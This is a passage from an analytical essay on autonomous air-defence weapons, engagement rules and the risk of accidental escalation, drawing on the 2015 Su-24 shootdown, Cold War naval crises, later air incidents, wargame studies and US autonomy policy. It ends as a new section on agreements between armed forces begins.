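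People face the same uncertainty, but they can use information that no one thought to include in the rule. A Turkish controller could have known that Russian bombers had crossed into Hatay the month before, or asked a colleague which air force was bombing the Turkmen that morning. If Durmuş told the truth, General Ünal apparently knew whose planes they were. An automated system could have used these facts only if someone had given it access to them and set the required level of certainty.

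### One rule in every battery

The general argument against relying on such systems goes back to a 2016 CNAS report by Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. He pointed out that any complex weapon will sometimes fail because of a software fault, enemy interference or a situation its designers did not foresee. The harm then depends on how much the weapon does before someone regains control. A person who chooses each target can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon may repeat it until it runs out of targets or ammunition. This could cause a series of friendly-fire losses, or an escalation between states that neither government intended.

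The largest difference between human crews and automatic batteries is that a software fault repeats the same error in every battery. Suppose that ten human crews each have a 10% chance of misjudging a certain kind of contact, and that their errors are independent. On average, one crew will be wrong, and the chance that all ten will be wrong is one in ten billion. Now suppose that ten batteries run the same software, which has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it misjudge that contact. The average is still one wrong battery, but the chance that all ten will be wrong is now one in ten. Real crews' errors are not fully independent, since Patriot crews, for example, used the same manuals and had all been trained to trust the same system. But people with the same training still differ in how long they hesitate, and in October 2015 Turkish pilots let Russian aircraft go even though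 a published rule covered every military aircraft from Syria. An automatic battery with that rule would have fired at those aircraft in the first week of Russia's bombing campaign if they had first ignored warnings.

A system can also fire faster than anyone can recall the order. In the border example, an officer who learned of the launch when it happened would have 14 to 19 seconds to identify the target, decide that the shot was a mistake and send the missile a self-destruct command, if it could accept one. If several batteries had the same fault, officers would have to stop them all within that time. If the other side's defences were also automatic, the next shot might come before either government knew about the first.

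An adversary can also learn the rule. It can learn what human pilots look for too, since Poland published the signs its pilots use, but a machine that always responds to the same track in the same way is easier to study. An air force could send cheap drones towards the border at different heights and speeds, note when the radar locks on, and keep its bombers just outside the conditions for firing. It might instead want to provoke the battery into firing. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to the Pentagon about its plans that June, worried that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents. Adversaries would have a motive, because a country might restrict US bases or overflights if an American weapon hit its aircraft or citizens by mistake.

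Supporters of automated weapons reply that such weapons have often worked. The 2021 CNAS paper traces them back to an American homing torpedo of 1943 and calls the long record "effective, reliable, and safe". But that phrase describes weapons that people launch at targets they have already chosen. The paper accepts that the risk of hitting the wrong target is higher when the weapon selects the target. Its best example of a safe autonomous weapon is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the mines were. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested another autonomous weapon, LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that searched for missile launchers, but never fielded it, because the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area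 it searched and the time it spent searching.

So the good record depends a great deal on where the weapons were used and what else was there. A warship's automated defence against sea-skimming missiles is fairly close to the CAPTOR case, since few harmless things fly towards a ship at that height and speed. The air over the Turkish-Syrian border was quite different, because Syrian, Russian and coalition aircraft shared it, and the consequences of hitting one ranged from minor to a seven-month breach with a nuclear power.

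CNAS also argues that AI could reduce misidentification, which caused about half of the civilian casualties attributed to US forces in one analysis of operations in Afghanistan. Human operators made most of those errors, which is a good reason to let machines help with identification even where they are not allowed to fire. A system that could tell a Russian Su-24 from a Syrian one would have removed the main difficulty with the rule "if Russian, ask".

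### Supervising aircraft that surprise their operators

A veto helps only if the supervisor can tell when to use it. With older systems, this was simple in principle. An uncrewed aircraft that lost contact with its pilot followed a fixed list of approved actions, so anything else it did was a malfunction. Newer software can choose actions that nobody listed, and some of these may be better than what the operator expected, so an unexpected action is not necessarily a malfunction.

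In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes this as a test pilot who has flown with the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets intended to accompany fighters. He writes that one keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". His instinct was to stop a test when the aircraft did something unexpected, but now the unexpected action might be correct. Search reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for these aircraft. He found that existing manuals and directives teach operators only to approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules, and do not help them judge whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken".

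He proposes a separate manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the machine, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. It would also express the risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare. This last point applies equally to air defence. A lieutenant can supervise an automatic battery more closely with one track on the screen than during a raid of fifty missiles, when the automatic mode is most useful.

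Search's advice to expect surprises and judge them on their merits suits combat better than a peacetime border. An uncrewed jet that unexpectedly turns towards an enemy to protect a pilot may save a life in a war, but the same turn near Hatay might take it into Syria, and the operator would have seconds to decide whether it was a good move. Where a wrong move could start a crisis, the test pilot's old habit of stopping the machine first seems the better default, at least before it uses a weapon.

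### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on such weapons. Its latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the 2021 CNAS paper points out, it does not require a person to approve or even watch every engagement. It does require a review, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must do so again before the armed forces field it.

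Many air defence systems are exempt from that review. Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) goes through the directive's text and explains what changed. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Aircraft count as equipment, even with a crew inside. The 2012 version required the weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could physically switch it off if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped this requirement and also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack is not sudden or massed.

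A battery with Turkey's rule would probably not qualify for the exemption, because a bomber crossing a corner of the country is not attacking the battery's base. An American commander also could not use an approved system to police a border without a new review. According to Scharre, a modified system needs one if its mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved before. It is less clear whether the directive would require a review if a crew left the software unchanged and only entered different conditions.

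The directive also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions or, if it can't, to stop or ask for further instructions. This addresses Scharre's worry about a machine that keeps firing, but it would not have saved the Su-24, because the shot fell within any time and area limit Turkey was likely to set. The directive also requires weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The 2023 text weakens this requirement, because testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, where the earlier version said "ensure".

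This policy may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. No revised text appeared to be public by early December, but the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it.

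That doctrine predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the first is about the future and the second about the present. But under the doctrine, humans would move from approving actions to vetoing them, and Patriot crews in 2003 had trouble with both tasks.

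The Pentagon is meanwhile building an organisation to field such weapons faster. According to a memo of 30 November, a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Supervision is getting less attention. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically (KJZZ, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

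## Whether a shootdown escalates: history and wargames

An engagement rule can determine whether a missile is fired, but the state that loses the aircraft still decides how to respond. Russia answered the loss of its Su-24 mainly with sanctions, and Trump called off his strike on Iran, so neither shootdown led to fighting between the countries involved. Some people fear that with automated air defences such restraint would fail, and that forces would fire back at each other before their governments understood what had started the exchange. Navies have already faced a similar situation with human crews acting on standing orders.

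### Crises on three levels

Bouchard thought that a crisis contains several sequences of moves at once, although accounts usually describe only one, in which one government acts and the other responds. In his theory of "stratified interaction", national leaders bargain with each other, major commands respond to the opposing commands, and ships and aircraft react to whatever is in front of them. The commands, ships and aircraft act partly on their own, under rules of engagement and other standing guidance, even if the leaders believe they closely control their forces.

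Three conditions make this likely:

- Delegated control. Leaders cannot make every operational decision, so commanders on the scene make many of them.
- Tight coupling. Each side's forces watch the other's with their own sensors, so a move by one quickly brings a countermove without either having to hear from its capital.
- Acute crisis. As the introduction to his book *Command in Crisis* (1991) explains, both governments think important interests are at stake and see a growing danger of war, but neither wants one.

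The Syrian border in November 2015 arguably met the first two conditions, but Russia and Turkey were hardly in an acute crisis until the F-16 fired. Bouchard assumed that an incident would not lead to war unless the states were already in a hostile confrontation. His theory therefore applies less to the shot itself than to the weeks after it, when Russian fighters escorted bombers near the border and both air forces expected trouble.

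A captain who moves to protect his own ship also threatens the ship opposite. Because the first salvo can decide a naval battle, both captains may have reason to shoot first even when neither government does. Bouchard thought this nearly happened in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. The White House was using the US Sixth Fleet to send political signals, and its orders left the ships easy targets for the Soviet Navy. American commanders responded, probably without Nixon's knowledge, by keeping their weapons aimed at Soviet ships that carried anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Navy meanwhile practised attacks on the American ships, but the American commanders held fire because they knew or presumed that these were exercises. Bouchard judged that several incidents could have set off a battle that neither government could have stopped until the first engagements were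 over.

### Eight cases, none of which ran away

Bouchard compared four crises in which the US Navy took part and four attacks on its ships. He sorted what happened between the forces into six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Where he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unified interaction | Leaders directly control the forces | Nowhere |
| Parallel stratified interaction | Commanders act on standing guidance, and their actions support the leaders' aims | Cuba 1962, Arab-Israeli war 1967, and the attacks on USS *Liberty* (1967), *Pueblo* (1968) and *Stark* (1987) |
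| Momentary decoupling | Leaders briefly lose control and quickly regain it | Taiwan Strait 1958, possibly the 1973 war |
| Decoupling, then disengagement | The forces clash, and commanders on the scene stop the fight | Tonkin Gulf 1964 |
| Inadvertent tactical escalation | A clash grows and draws in more forces | Nowhere |
| Inadvertent strategic escalation | Major commands widen the fighting without their leaders' orders | Nowhere |

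Elsewhere in the dissertation, Bouchard lists momentary decoupling in 1962 and 1967, so he evidently found it hard to tell when a commander had stopped serving his government's aims. But he is consistent about the top and bottom of the table. Even during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy did not control the hunt for Soviet submarines, and he ordered the boarding of the freighter *Marucla* without directing how the Navy did it. None of this led to the spiral that theories of escalation predict.

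The fight between USS *Maddox* and North Vietnamese torpedo boats on 2 August 1964 shows how a clash can die down. The boats turned away about twenty minutes after *Maddox* opened fire. *Maddox* chased them briefly but couldn't get closer. Jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* then attacked the boats and hit one, and the commander of the Seventh Fleet then ordered a halt, all without direction from President Johnson.

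Bouchard found several reasons why naval clashes tend to end this way. Ships need to regroup after an exchange of fire, and commanders dislike fighting in circumstances they cannot predict. A captain may shoot in self-defence, but only the president can order retaliation, so the captain has to ask for permission to do more once the immediate threat has passed. His superiors usually check the first report before they order anything more. It also helps if the two sides can communicate and observe some tacit rules of behaviour.

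Much of this depends on what happens after the first shot. Suppose that each shot has a probability r of bringing another in return. The expected number of further shots is

r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r).

If each shot provokes an average of r shots in return, the first shot leads to an average of one more in total when r is 0.5 and nine more when r is 0.9. Requiring a captain to ask permission before retaliating keeps r low, but two automatic batteries that return fire whenever they are fired on could bring it close to 1.

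Speed matters too, but mainly when r is high. If leaders need half an hour to learn of a clash and stop it, crews who exchange a shot every 15 minutes can add only two shots, while batteries that exchange one every 30 seconds can add 60. With r at 0.99 and enough ammunition, the batteries would fire about 45 more shots on average before anyone intervened. With r at 0.5, they would add only about one. Requiring the system to stop after defending itself may therefore do more good than slowing it down.

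### How much eight cases can prove

Eight cases without a runaway exchange are weak evidence that such exchanges are very rare. If each crisis had a 30% chance of running out of control, all eight would still end safely about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The table lists only the Tonkin Gulf case as a decoupled clash that the commanders then stopped. The cases were also not a random sample. Bouchard acknowledges in the introduction to *Command in Crisis* that no crisis since the Second World War had escalated into a war involving the United States, so he could not study how crises run out of control, only what seemed to have prevented it.

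He expected his theory to apply to other conventional forces, but with different risks. Borders usually keep armies apart, while opposing ships mingle on the open sea, so ground forces should be less likely to start fighting by accident, but they may be harder to separate once they do. Air forces on a border face some of each danger, because they normally have a line between them but can cross it in seconds.

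On 4 August, two days after the first clash in the Tonkin Gulf, *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, at night and in poor weather. Historians now generally think it never happened. Johnson nevertheless ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that night, and Congress soon authorised him to use force in the region. He and his advisers decided to act on a false report, so neither the strikes nor the war that followed resulted from captains acting outside the president's control.

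This sequence matches the three conditions under which Bouchard thought restraints on escalation could fail: leaders have long been frustrated with an adversary, that adversary has just attacked, and everyone from the president to the commander on the scene agrees on retaliating. American officials had drafted a congressional resolution in May 1964 and prepared target lists by June. With so much already agreed, few people had reason to question the second report.

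Bouchard set out to study loss of control over forces at sea but concluded, to his surprise, that the greatest danger of war may come from decisions by national leaders. He advised that after an unintended clash, a president should communicate with the other side before trying to direct the ships himself.

### The U-2 over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet missiles shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not ordered the shot. The Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, had reserved the decision for himself, but his subordinates could not reach him while the U-2 was crossing Cuba. Two of them, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, expected an American attack soon and did not want the aircraft to get away with pictures of their positions, so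 they gave the order to fire.

All three of Bouchard's conditions were present, and the shot was a clear case of decoupling. The generals had a plausible military reason to fire, but they fired while Khrushchev was trying to negotiate an end to the crisis. Withholding authority failed to prevent the shot because the officers below Pliyev treated his absence as a reason to decide for themselves.

Four days before the shootdown, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if Soviet or Cuban forces shot down a U-2, the United States should attack the missile site responsible. They had also arranged for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to order the attack if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was clear. When the White House learned of the loss that afternoon, several advisers thought Moscow had deliberately escalated, and some wanted to carry out the plan.

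Kennedy put off the strike. He wanted to see whether the Soviets would fire again at the next day's flights, and was prepared to order attacks if they did. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned him that pressure to shoot back was growing. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles.

The agreed reprisal, to attack the site that shot down a U-2, resembled a pre-set engagement rule. If Kennedy had turned it into standing permission for the Air Force, American aircraft might have bombed Soviet troops that afternoon over a shootdown that Khrushchev had not ordered. Kennedy did not know that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons. The case therefore supports Bouchard's view that a local shot need not escalate, but only because the reply required a new decision by the president.

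The Cuban missile crisis is less reassuring about what would have happened after a second shootdown. Kennedy was prepared to tolerate the loss of one aircraft, but another loss would have looked like confirmation that Moscow intended the attacks. The two sides were also lucky elsewhere that day. Another U-2 strayed over eastern Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it while American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to escort it home, but the fighters never met.

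### The Russian pilot who thought he had permission

Sixty years later, a Russian pilot fired at a British aircraft with up to 30 people aboard. The RC-135W Rivet Joint, an unarmed RAF plane that collects radio and radar signals, was over the Black Sea on 29 September 2022 when two armed Su-27 fighters approached it. The encounter lasted about 90 minutes, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Su-27 ‘Released Missile’ Near RAF Rivet Joint Aircraft Over Black Sea* (2022).

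The public heard a mild version at first. According to the BBC's *Russian jet released missile near RAF aircraft over Black Sea*, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to his Russian counterpart to express concern. Russia replied on 10 October, blaming a technical malfunction and acknowledging that the aircraft had been in international airspace. Ten days later, Wallace told Parliament that a fighter had "released a missile in the vicinity" of the plane. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia fires missile near British aircraft over Black Sea*, he did not consider this a deliberate escalation.

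Nearly a year after the incident, three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a very different account, based on Russian communications that the Rivet Joint had intercepted. *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (BBC, 2023) reports their claim that a pilot believed he had permission to fire and launched a missile, which missed. According to the Independent, the ground station had sent words to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as clearance, but the other did not think they had permission, and the two began to argue. A second missile then fell from the wing, either because someone aborted the launch or because the weapon failed.

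If the sources are right, this was decoupling through an ambiguous order, one of the seven causes on Bouchard's list. "You have the target" could mean that the pilot's radar had found the aircraft, that he was responsible for following it, or that he could shoot it down. A digital command with only one meaning would have removed this ambiguity. But two machines running the same software would have interpreted a mistaken command in the same way, with no second pilot to object. The second pilot's objection came too late to stop the first missile, though it may have affected what happened to the second.

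Britain publicly accepted the malfunction story, though its officials may well have known it was false, since the crew could listen to the Russian communications. Accepting it let both governments treat the incident as closed, without Russia admitting that a pilot had tried to shoot down the plane or Wallace saying what Britain would do about it. In private, Britain may have been much more worried than it let on.

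The missile missed, which limits what can be concluded from the British reply. If it had killed everyone aboard, Wallace could not have described the incident as the release of a missile in the plane's vicinity. Britain had three weeks to decide what to tell Parliament because there was no wreckage and no one had died.

Britain's practical response also carried some risk. It suspended the patrols, then resumed them with Typhoon fighters as escorts. The escorts made the next Rivet Joint harder to attack, but they also put armed British and Russian aircraft close together. In a future misunderstanding, a British pilot could shoot back under his own right of self-defence.

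### Kuwait and the three F-15s

The relationship between the two states can matter more than the size of the loss. On 1 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command confirms the losses, notes that Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and thanks Kuwaiti forces for their support.

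The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays reports from unnamed sources that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Janes calls the claim that one F/A-18 shot down all three jets uncorroborated. But which weapon was used matters little to the diplomatic comparison. Kuwait destroyed three aircraft, compared with Turkey's one in 2015, and was thanked the next day. The United States had no reason to suspect that Kuwait wanted to attack it, and no one had died. If Iranian missiles had brought down the same jets, the Americans would have treated the loss as part of the war.

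### Are accidental wars rare?

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who studies military technology and escalation, argues that wars seldom begin without a decision by political leaders. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that CNAS excerpts, he cites Kennedy's restraint over the U-2 as an example. Leaders decide whether and how to answer an attack, and they often try to calm things down because a war may not serve their interests. He thinks that to do that, they need a direct or indirect channel to the other side and an outcome that lets both governments claim some success.

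His recent examples come from the Middle East. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers. The United States took five days to respond, and bombed militias and Iranian-linked sites in Iraq and Syria but not Iran itself. In April 2024 Iran fired a very large number of missiles and drones at Israel, but no full-scale war followed. If leaders can avoid war after attacks this serious, one mistaken shot at a border seems unlikely to start one automatically.

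Israel and Iran fought a war in June 2025, and the United States was fighting Iran by March 2026. Governments chose to launch major operations in both cases, which fits the claim that wars are not accidents. But restraint after one attack evidently did not settle the conflict, and the earlier attacks may have made the later decisions easier.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. If an accidental war is one that no leader authorised, there are very few, because somebody almost always orders the large attack that turns an incident into a war. Johnson ordered the strikes of August 1964, but partly because of an attack that probably never happened. If the term also covers wars that leaders chose because of an error and would otherwise have avoided, accidents have been more important than Lin-Greenberg's title suggests.

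The more serious objection for automated weapons is that restraint has usually depended on time to think. Kennedy had the rest of a day and the following night, Wallace had weeks, and the Americans had five days in 2024. They could find out more, talk to the other side and discard their first idea. If a battery fires back within seconds, a leader can't show restraint until his own forces have replied, and perhaps the other side's forces have replied to that. He can still stop the exchange, but by then more people have died and there is more anger.

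Lin-Greenberg could reasonably answer that leaders know this and so have reason to limit what their weapons may do without them. Bouchard's cases partly support him, because the American rules separated self-defence from retaliation before anyone worried about AI. The historical record therefore gives some grounds for optimism about automated defences that stop when the immediate attack stops, but it is much less informative about systems authorised to attack the launcher, airfield or ship from which the shot came.

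### What a crew changes

Wargames let researchers study responses that governments have rarely had to make. Players act as military or political leaders in an imagined crisis, learn what the other side has done, and decide what to do. Most wargames have one group play one scenario, so researchers can't tell which detail of the scenario caused the players' decisions.

In *Wargame of Drones* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2022), Lin-Greenberg ran the same crisis wargame with different teams of national security professionals, varying whether the adversary shot down a drone or an aircraft with people aboard. Teams that lost a drone tended to respond with less force. He compared the results with a survey experiment and historical cases, and called the pattern "remote-controlled restraint".

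One explanation for this is that losing a drone leaves no crew to rescue from enemy territory, and no captured airmen or families to put pressure on the government. Players may also be less angry about losing a machine. Trump's remark that a crew aboard the Global Hawk would have mattered fits either explanation. He still came close to bombing Iran, so the absence of a crew does not guarantee restraint.

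The comparison is much stronger evidence than a single game, but team experiments produce few independent decisions. Players within a team influence each other, so 40 people in eight teams provide eight decisions, not 40. Suppose three of the four teams that lose a crewed aircraft retaliate, but only one of the four that lose a drone. A difference that large could still be due to chance. If the kind of aircraft had no effect and four of the eight teams were going to retaliate anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the crewed group in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 24% of the time. If all four crewed teams and no drone teams retaliated, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 70. A survey can reach far more people, though most respondents have never had to advise a president and spend only a few minutes on the crisis.

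### Autonomous forces on both sides

A 2020 RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, comes closer to the case of two automatic batteries. It used a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. Both sides had autonomous weapons, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

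The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also switched their forces to greater autonomy to signal that they were serious, an application of Schelling's advice about binding oneself. But the switch that makes a threat more believable also removes the pause in which a commander might have asked for instructions. The RAND team thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals that an adversary wants to de-escalate. A ship's crew may slow down and turn away to offer a way out, but software that classifies tracks might register only the new course and speed.

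The team also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. A government that puts its own people in danger shows that it cares about the outcome, and an attacker knows that killing them would probably bring a response. An adversary who expects the restraint that follows the loss of a drone has less reason to leave the drone alone.

These findings come from one game with imagined weapons. If its designers assumed that autonomous systems react within seconds and cannot recognise an offer to stop, those assumptions partly explain the players' difficulties. The game is useful for finding a way escalation could happen that few people would have thought of by looking only at the weapons, such as using autonomy settings as threats. It cannot show how likely this is in a real crisis. Because players know nobody will die, they may take risks that a real minister would refuse, or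 they may be more cautious because colleagues are watching.

### When the machine fired by mistake

Lin-Greenberg's games varied who was aboard the target. For an autonomous air defence battery, how the victim's government would react to learning that no person had chosen to fire matters at least as much. That government might be less angry, because a malfunction is not a sign of hostile intent. The Rivet Joint incident suggests that governments find such explanations convenient, since Britain publicly accepted a malfunction as the cause even though its own intercepts apparently contradicted this.

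But a software fault could also make the victim more anxious, because the same fault may be present in every battery along the border, whereas a reckless pilot can be grounded. The victim would want to know whether all the batteries had been switched off, and the other government might not want to reveal that its air defences were down. An autonomous weapon also gives a state an easy excuse for a shot it intended. If Turkey had blamed its software in 2015, Russia would have had little way of checking the claim and good reason to doubt it, because Turkey had announced a rule that called for that shot.

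A useful experiment would keep the shot and the casualties the same and vary the explanation. Some teams would be told that a pilot had misunderstood an order, and others that a battery had fired by itself. Some of the second group would also receive evidence that the batteries had since been shut off. If that evidence affected the teams' responses more than who or what had fired, governments would have a reason to agree in advance on how to demonstrate a shutdown.

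### More room for force, and more use of it

Some analysts expect uncrewed systems to make crises safer, because these systems let governments use force without killing anyone. Shooting down a drone can show resolve with little harm, and the owner can accept the loss or destroy a drone in return. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support this view, as does the fact that NATO fighters shot at drones over Poland but escorted crewed jets away from Estonia.

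The lower stakes of losing a drone may also encourage governments to send more aircraft into dangerous places and to shoot at more of them. Suppose a state loses one crewed aircraft in a decade, with a 50% chance of a military reprisal, so the expected number of reprisals is 0.5. If it instead loses 20 drones, each with a 5% chance of a reprisal, the expected number doubles to 1. These figures are invented, but three shots at American drones in about a month in 2019 suggest that the number of incidents can rise quickly once both sides think losing a drone matters little.

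The extra room also depends on the target having no crew, and whether the launcher has a crew makes little difference. If one uncrewed fighter shoots down another, both governments may be able to quarrel without losing any aircrew. But an automatic battery on the Turkish border would still have fired at a bomber with two men in it.

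## Rules that keep the political decision with political leaders

Turkey could have let the Su-24 go and still kept the right to defend its border. For example, it could have reserved decisions about Russian aircraft for a minister, or ignored very short crossings. Such measures need not limit self-defence against an attack already under way, because they apply to aircraft that might be dangerous but have not shown that they are. Their usual drawback is that a real attacker gains time or finds a way around the rule.

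### Tiers by nationality

Under a tiered rule, the aircraft's nationality determines who may approve the shot. A battery crew might decide on aircraft from a state the country is already fighting, a general on those from an unfriendly neighbour, and a minister on those from a nuclear power. According to Colonel Durmuş, Turkey had such a rule and still shot down the Su-24, because the highest authority under the rule was the air force commander. The controllers had five minutes to reach Prime Minister Davutoğlu, and referring the decision to him could have changed the outcome, though he might have given the same order.

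The difficult case is an aircraft nobody has identified. Suppose that a quick shot at a Syrian intruder is worth 5 units to Turkey, that shooting down a Russian one costs 50, and that s is the chance that this intruder is Russian. Firing without asking pays only when

5(1 − s) > 50s, which means when s < 1/11, or about 9%.

In 2013, before Russia began bombing in Syria, s was close to zero. By November 2015, with Russian bombers operating just across the border, it must have been far above 9%. Given these invented figures for harm, the controllers should have treated any unknown aircraft as Russian once Russia's campaign began.

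The drawback is a slower response to every silent Syrian aircraft. If the tier were published, Russian pilots would also learn that they run less risk than Syrian ones, which would weaken the rule as a deterrent.

### Distance and time inside the border

A government can instead tell its forces to ignore an intruder until it has gone a certain distance or stayed a certain time. The Su-24 went only about 2 kilometres into Turkey, so forces with a 5-kilometre threshold would not have fired on it, whatever its nationality and whether or not the minister was available.

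If a government forbids its forces to fire on aircraft within 5 kilometres of the border, anything of value in that strip is undefended during the 20 seconds a jet takes to cross it at 900 kilometres an hour. The government can make an exception for aircraft that release a weapon, but by then the weapon is already on its way. It should also expect the other side to discover the strip and exploit it. One answer is to count the crossings and refer the third in any month to a minister, who can decide whether to protest, have the aircraft escorted or order a missile fired.

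The state flying the aircraft can also keep a buffer. By the American figures, the Global Hawk was about 12 kilometres outside Iran's territorial sea when Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired. A route 50 kilometres further out would have made its location harder to dispute. It would also have produced less detailed surveillance and might have looked like giving up the right to fly in international airspace.

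### Permissions that run out

Davutoğlu signed his directive on 10 October 2015. If it had been valid for 30 days, it would have expired on 9 November, about two weeks before the shootdown, and someone would have had to ask him for a new one. He might well have signed it at once, because he still defended the rule after leaving office. An expiry date gives a minister a reason to review a rule, but it doesn't ensure that the rule will change.

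Permission to fire can also lapse when a specified event occurs, such as another country's air force arriving in the area or peace talks opening. In Tehran in January 2020, the most useful condition would have been that the airspace was closed to airliners. If permission to fire at fast contacts had depended on that, the Revolutionary Guards would have had to choose between closing the airport and adopting a stricter rule for firing.

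It is less obvious whether rules should loosen or tighten when tension rises. Commanders want more freedom to fire because an attack has become more likely, while ministers want to delegate less because a wrong shot has become more dangerous. Both are right, so a sensible compromise is to leave the self-defence rules unchanged and refer every other decision to higher authority until the crisis has passed.

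Expiry dates have their own problems. A minister who signs the same page every month for three years will probably stop reading it. Software would also apply the date exactly, so a battery could stop firing in the middle of a raid because its renewal had not arrived.

### Targets with and without crews

NATO members already fire more readily at drones than at crewed aircraft, and a government could write this distinction into its rules. Crews would have standing permission to fire at drones and missiles, while a minister would decide about aircraft with people aboard. This would have protected the Su-24 but not the Global Hawk. That is arguably the right result, since Trump cited the absence of a crew when explaining why he called off his strike.

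This rule has a weakness, because a radar track does not show whether anyone is aboard. The operator near Tehran mistook an airliner for a cruise missile, and Russia may argue that its forces mistook Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 for a drone. A loose rule for drones therefore endangers airliners unless the air-defense crew must first check flight plans or call the nearest airport to make sure the target is not a crewed aircraft. The check takes time, and an attacker could exploit it by fitting a drone with a civil transponder.

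Crewed and uncrewed aircraft may also fly close together. The P-8 patrol aircraft was near the Global Hawk when Iran fired, and the US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters. A missile aimed at an uncrewed aircraft could hit the crewed one instead.

### A veto with time to use it

A human veto works only if the supervisor can notice what the system is about to do, check the system's label against another source, decide, and send the order to stop. Suppose this takes 90 seconds, or four minutes if the supervisor has to telephone a minister. The time available differed greatly among the cases, and some did not allow this much.

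| Shot | Time available | What a supervisor could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Perhaps 10 minutes | Consulted a national leader |
| Su-24, 2015 | 5 minutes | Consulted a general, and perhaps a minister |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Made one quick call, with working equipment |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 10 seconds, by Hajizadeh's account | Reacted to the screen |

Supervisors need independent information as well as time to decide whether to veto a shot. Admiral Less had time to refuse the shot at Iran Air 655, but he had no information of his own. An air force could test its supervisors by inserting false tracks into exercises and counting how many they catch. If they approve firing on nearly all of them, their veto has little practical effect.

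A Kh-101 cruise missile flies more than 20 kilometres in 90 seconds, so making every shot wait for a proper check would let some missiles through. Placing radars further forward would allow more time for checks, but it would be very expensive. Without those radars, the government has to limit automatic fire to tracks that almost nothing except a missile could produce, and give people time to consider the rest.

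### When communications fail

When the decision to fire is reserved for a superior, forces need a rule for what to do if they can't reach that person. The cautious default is to hold fire except in self-defence. The Soviet generals in Cuba in 1962 and the Iranian operator in 2020 both lost contact with the superior who was supposed to decide, and both fired. A machine that could not launch without a signal from headquarters would have held fire, so in this respect it might protect political control better than people did.

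The obvious objection is that an attacker would jam the link first. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on any night, that attackers jam the link 90% of the time, and that it fails by itself on 1% of nights. The chance that a dead link means an attack is then

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08.

About 92% of link failures are harmless, so holding fire makes sense in peacetime. But if the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 20, there is about an 83% chance that a battery holding fire after a link failure is doing so during a raid. A second link that uses different equipment helps, as does letting the battery defend itself at short range, but neither fully protects a city behind the battery.

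### Agreements between armed forces

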